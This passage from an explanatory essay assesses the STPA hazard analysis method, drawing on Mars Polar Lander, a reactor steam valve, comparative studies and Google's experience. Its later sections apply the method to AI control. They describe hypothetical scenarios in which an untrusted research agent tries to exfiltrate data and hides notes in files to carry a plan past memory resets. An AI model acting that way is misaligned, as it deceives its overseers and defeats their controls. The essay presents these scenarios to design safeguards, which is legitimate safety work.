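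Both ways depend on somebody knowing that unfolding legs can set off a touchdown sensor. Some people on the Mars Polar Lander project had evidence of this from a test on 16 June 1997, which showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering them. The JPL Special Review Board thought the engineer responsible for the sensors would probably have known about the signals, but that engineer was not at the review. Thomas's question about what shakes the legs in flight would have helped only if it had reached that engineer or someone else who knew the test results.

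The board's findings also complicate Thomas's comparison. He says in his slides that the safety assessment relied on failure-based methods, such as fault trees, and overlooked the missing software requirement. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL specialists prepared one that included a premature touchdown signal. The team dropped its concerns after Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software's design and testing.

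So a failure-based method had identified the right scenario, but the specialists accepted a wrong answer about it. STPA analysts could have received the same answer. Thomas's class 1 scenario might still have made the error easier to find, because it leads to a specific requirement that a reviewer could have looked for in the software specification.

Thomas concedes that the formal process has more rules than the older way of building scenarios and takes longer to teach and learn. He is unsure whether it takes longer to carry out, and says it took less time in some cases. He reports that it gives analysts more guidance, reduces repetition, produces better results on very complex systems and depends less on who does the analysis. He also says that in industrial trials it has always found cases that people had overlooked. His slides include no measurements of these benefits or drawbacks.

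The forms let a reviewer check whether analysts have written a scenario in every class for every unsafe control action, which was hard when each analyst chose where to look. The drawback is the number of questions. Each unsafe control action produces four scenarios, and Thomas asks analysts to consider causes with and without a failure for each. A system with 100 unsafe control actions would therefore start with 800 questions, although many of them will share an answer.

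## Why the method is used on software and AI, and how well it works

The argument for using STPA on software has four premises:

1. Software carries out its instructions and does not wear out.
2. Most serious accidents involving software come from flawed requirements.
3. Analysts who start from component failures tend to overlook flawed requirements.
4. Analysts can ask which commands are unsafe, and in which context, without starting from a failure.

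The first premise is close to true by definition. A valve that worked yesterday can stick today, but a program with the same state and inputs does the same thing until somebody changes it or its hardware breaks. Its faults exist from the start and can stay hidden until circumstances change. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and destroyed itself on its first launch. Part of its software treated a floating-point number as a 16-bit integer, and that part had worked on the Ariane 4.

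Leveson makes the second claim in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she contrasts flawed requirements with coding errors. How many accidents fit the claim depends on how one separates the two. Warsaw fits easily. Mars Polar Lander is a less clear case, because the right requirement existed but was left out of the software specification.

Defenders of the older methods can most easily dispute the third premise. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's parts, the ways each part can fail and the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from the unwanted event instead. Neither method gives analysts an obvious way to include a part that does what its requirements specify.

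But analysts who apply FMEA to software count incorrect behaviour as a failure even when nothing has broken. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) includes an FMEA table for a car's collision-avoidance system that lists an "erroneous specification" as a possible cause of a wrong speed calculation. The JPL specialists' fault tree for Mars Polar Lander also included the premature touchdown signal. The older methods can therefore record a flawed requirement, but like SHARD, they usually judge behaviour against what the designers specified. This gives an analyst less reason to question the specification itself, though how much that matters in practice is an empirical question.

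### A valve that is unsafe open and unsafe shut

In his thesis, Thomas tried his procedure on a nuclear power plant, a generalised version of the EPR, which is a pressurised water reactor with fully digital controls. He had a small grant from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the work. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor runs through tubes in a steam generator, where it boils separate, clean water, and the steam drives the turbine. The main steam isolation valve is on the pipe that carries the steam away from the generator.

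The valve normally stays open. Closing it isolates the steam generator if a tube ruptures, or if the steam line or the pipe supplying clean water leaks. Closing the valve also cuts off the normal route by which heat leaves the reactor, so other cooling systems have to take over.

Four controllers can order the valve to close: the human operator, an automatic protection system, an automatic backup to that system, and a further controller that the plant's designers class as not safety-related. Their commands go to a priority module, which decides which ones to pass on. Thomas used four variables with two values each, which gives 16 contexts:

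| Rupture or leak | Other cooling | Contexts | Closing the valve | Leaving it open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Adequate | 1 | Hazardous: shuts down the reactor | Safe |
| None | Inadequate | 1 | Hazardous: also overheats the reactor | Safe |
| One or more | Adequate | 7 | Safe if the timing is right | Hazardous |
| One or more | Inadequate | 7 | Hazardous | Hazardous |

In the last seven contexts, both choices are hazardous. If a tube has ruptured and the other cooling is inadequate, closing the valve can overheat the reactor, and leaving it open lets radioactive material into the turbine side of the plant. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses might not have considered these contexts for this valve. The working answer was to leave the valve open when only a tube has ruptured, because this keeps as much cooling as possible,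 and to close it in the other six contexts. Existing controllers did not account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve on any rupture.

This conflict can arise without any controller malfunctioning, which supports the fourth premise. The contexts do contain faults, though, usually a broken pipe together with weak cooling, and a fault tree can represent that combination. Thomas didn't run another method alongside his own, so his study shows that the table leads an analyst to the conflict, but not that an analyst using a fault tree would have missed it.

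A second result concerns how work is divided between people and automation. A ruptured tube is hard to detect from the normal indicators, and radiation in the steam line alone did not trigger the protection system. The designers relied on the operator to step in. Thomas points out that an operator may hesitate for fear of a needless shutdown, or may have learned over years to leave such events to the automation. He suggests making radiation in the steam line a major indicator. He also criticises the common habit among engineers of treating A as non-critical because B backs it up, and B as non-critical because it is only a backup.

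The study covers one valve and one steam generator, and relies on public information. The grant did not cover analysis of the logic inside the priority module. Thomas asks specialists to review his answers for the seven contexts, and says the aim is to find the questions designers need to consider.

### Comparisons with the older methods

Leveson and Thomas write in the handbook that evaluations of STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. Thomas makes a similar claim about how his scenario process performed in industrial trials. Because both claims come from people who developed the method, comparisons by others are stronger evidence.

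For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in STPA, FMEA and fault trees. The students worked in three groups of seven on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system, and compiled a joint list of software safety requirements.

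| Method | Mean share of listed requirements | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 88 minutes |

The differences in requirements were statistically significant, as was the extra time for STPA. The groups using STPA still listed roughly 10% more requirements per minute than those using FMEA. Each task had a two-hour limit, so the STPA groups may have run out of time, in which case the experiment understates both what STPA can find and how long it takes.

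The researchers call the share "recall", which normally means the proportion of everything there is to find. But the three shares add up to 100%, which is possible only if no two methods produced the same requirement or if the total counts shared requirements more than once. The figure therefore measures the length of each list, not its completeness or the seriousness of its items. Each method's average is also based on only three group lists, and the researchers' group develops software for STPA.

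The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues is less favourable to STPA. One researcher applied STPA to the collision-avoidance system and found 22 hazards. Another, with 20 years in industry, applied FMEA to the same system and found 21. Together they found 30 distinct hazards, eight of which only the FMEA analyst found. These eight included a failed switch from automatic to manual braking, a slow operating system and an attacker posing as a sensor.

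The paper's diagram shows nine hazards that only the STPA analyst found, but its table lists 11. The table is probably right, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards. Three of the 11 describe the car braking unnecessarily. The "provided" type prompts an analyst to consider this, and the FMEA table has no entry for it. The STPA analyst also described causes in more detail, especially late or missing messages between components.

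Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results, but only one analyst used each method, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. This STPA analysis, first published in 2014, and the student experiment both predate Thomas's scenario classes, so neither tests them.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compares STPA with Functional Hazard Analysis, which practitioners often recommend for software-intensive systems, and concludes that STPA is the better choice. Two human factors studies compare STPA with other system-based methods. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme tested four methods against a benchmark analysis, with one analyst per method. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm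 rate. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) found that STPA identified the most risks, but the three methods they tested did not differ significantly in accuracy or consistency.

These studies suggest that STPA usually produces at least as many findings as the methods it was compared with, including some of a different kind. The studies are too small to show how much safer STPA makes a system.

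### Google's experience

Google has used STPA on its own software since 2021. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, explain that the company's earlier reliability work aimed to make systems behave as designed, which left open whether the design was right. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.)

The main example is a program that manages quotas of computing resources. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the program lowers the quota. Lowering it below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. Google's engineers had paid close attention to the rule for adjusting quotas, but less to the complicated calculation that supplied the program with each service's usage.

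In 2021 the program received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too small. It held the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene. But the designers hadn't made it notify anybody of the pending change, which caused a significant outage when it took effect. The program worked as designed throughout. Falzone and Treynor Sloss use the outage to illustrate the method, not as an example of STPA preventing an outage.

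Analyses of some of Google's most complex systems reportedly took weeks of engineering time each and found hundreds of scenarios, which the company then addressed through quick fixes and longer-term redesign. Klein says in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that using the method at the design stage has prevented major incidents. Thomas also co-wrote a report on a 2021 pilot. Mylius (2025) says in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

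These accounts are good evidence that the method finds real defects in pure software, since Google spent engineering time on repairs. They are weaker evidence that it works better than other methods, because people who run or promote the programme wrote them, and the accounts include no count of false alarms and no results from another method on the same systems.

Holthaus, a technical writer who works on the training, describes several difficulties with it. Google staff found examples such as Mars Polar Lander interesting but could not see how they applied to software. Two days were too few to teach people to draw a useful control structure. About half of those who registered for a three-day workshop turned up, and most who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google is now adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software, according to The Prodcast's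 *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. Thomas still takes part in the teaching. In March 2026, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus had workshop participants draw a control structure from a primer for Google's on-call engineers (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026).

### Judgement, effort and probabilities

One objection to STPA is that its results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, who use STPA themselves, accept in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. They reply that such methods make judgements open to audit and were never meant to eliminate them. This is a fair defence of a single, carefully reviewed analysis, but it doesn't fully answer Hulme and colleagues, who found only weak to moderate consistency when the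 same analysts repeated an analysis.

The extra 22 minutes in the student experiment and Google's trouble with training give some support to the objection about effort. Mylius replies that a team can start with the losses it cares about most, reuse much of the work later, and save money by finding defects before release. He also expects language models to take over part of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, traceable tasks. His argument about saving money is strongest where an accident would be very expensive. For a small system with well-understood parts, an FMEA may be enough.

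STPA also produces no probabilities. This matters when an analysis yields hundreds of scenarios and engineers must decide which to fix first, or when they must choose between two hazards, as with the steam valve. Analysts can rank scenarios by the severity of the losses they lead to, but risk also depends on how likely each scenario is.

The usual reply is that nobody has trustworthy probabilities for flawed requirements or unprecedented events. Carlucci and colleagues point out that loss of control over AI has no historical rate to start from, and that there is no established way to break it into measurable steps. The numbers in an FMEA can also be less informative than they look. Sulaman and colleagues scored severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplied the scores. The attacker posing as a sensor got the top score for severity but the lowest product of all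 21 entries, below a warning light that fails to come on, almost entirely because of a guess that such attacks are very rare. The objection still holds for hardware with good failure records, and engineers working on it have reason to use a quantitative method as well.

### An AI agent inside a company

AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out when they will add safeguards, but Mylius found in 2025 that these described expert workshops and discussions rather than a systematic hazard analysis. He applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier paper on "AI control", which is research on how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. In the scenario, a company uses a language model as an agent for its own research. The agent can read and change code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy.

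The control structure has 14 elements. They include the agent, the developer who gives it tasks, a weaker but trusted model that checks its work, a human auditor, and software called a scaffold, which passes messages between them and resets the agent's memory. A "blue team" of staff maintains the safeguards and can shut the deployment down. One line of the analysis runs as follows:

| Step | Entry |
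| --- | --- |
| Loss | The company loses intellectual property |
| Hazard | The agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders |
| Control action | The blue team shuts down the deployment |
| Unsafe control action | The blue team delays the shutdown after the agent tries to steal data |
| Loss scenario | The team detects the attempt but delays because of pressure to finish important research |

Mylius lists several causes for this scenario, including that the team may wrongly believe closer monitoring makes it safe to let the agent finish, and that security staff may lack the authority to overrule research managers. The monitoring itself works, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

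Some of his other entries show how much the method leaves to the analyst's judgment. In one, the scaffold orders a memory reset, but the reset fails. He lists this as an unsafe control action of the "not provided" type. Under the handbook's rules it belongs among the loss scenarios, because the scaffold did give the command. The mistake does little harm here, since he still identifies that nothing checks whether the reset succeeded.

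Mylius's paper is a demonstration that covers one of 18 hazards, only in the deployment phase, and develops four unsafe control actions chosen for variety. He does not claim that only STPA could find these causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. The earlier paper's safety argument was only a sketch, so finding gaps in it is a modest test of the method. Thomas commented on a draft, but he may not agree with the paper's conclusions.

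Later papers apply STPA to loss of control more broadly. Carlucci and colleagues use it with two related methods on a company's internal coding agent and find, among other things, that a correct intervention can come too late to work. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the control loop to organise the ways people could lose control of an AI system.

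### Controllers that nobody programmed

Barrett and colleagues note that an AI model can be both a controller and a controlled process, and that it can learn or adapt in ways that conventional components do not. This weakens the first premise of the argument for using the method on software. A neural network does its arithmetic exactly, but no engineer wrote down the rule that the arithmetic implements, so an analyst may have no specific requirement to find fault with.

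Much of STPA still works despite this. Because an unsafe control action refers to the true state of the world, an analyst who doesn't know how a network works can still state that it must not open the doors of a moving train, and can require a separate speed check that blocks the command. This also largely doesn't affect scenarios in which the input is wrong or something goes wrong after the controller has acted safely.

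Thomas's class 1 scenarios, in which the controller receives the right input but still acts unsafely, are hard to analyze when the controller is a neural network. In ordinary software, an analyst can look for a missing variable or a bad rule, and Holthaus says that scenarios at Google point to the responsible lines of code. A neural network may have no single variable that means "the train has stopped", and its rule is spread over a vast number of learned values. Analysts face a similar problem with human controllers, whose beliefs they infer from training, displays and interviews. They can run many more tests on an AI model than on a pilot, but they have less reason to assume that the model will behave sensibly in untested situations.

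An agent may also act unsafely when its beliefs are correct. In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent hides notes in ordinary files so it can continue a plan after its memory is reset. The false belief he identifies is the designers' assumption that the agent would use files only for its tasks. This analysis is a legitimate use of STPA, because designers are controllers too, and it leads to practical requirements such as tighter file permissions. It does not explain why the agent would form such a plan. Barrett and colleagues likewise leave alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the right aims, outside their framework. They say it is an open question whether the framework can be used on AI with general ability at or above human level.
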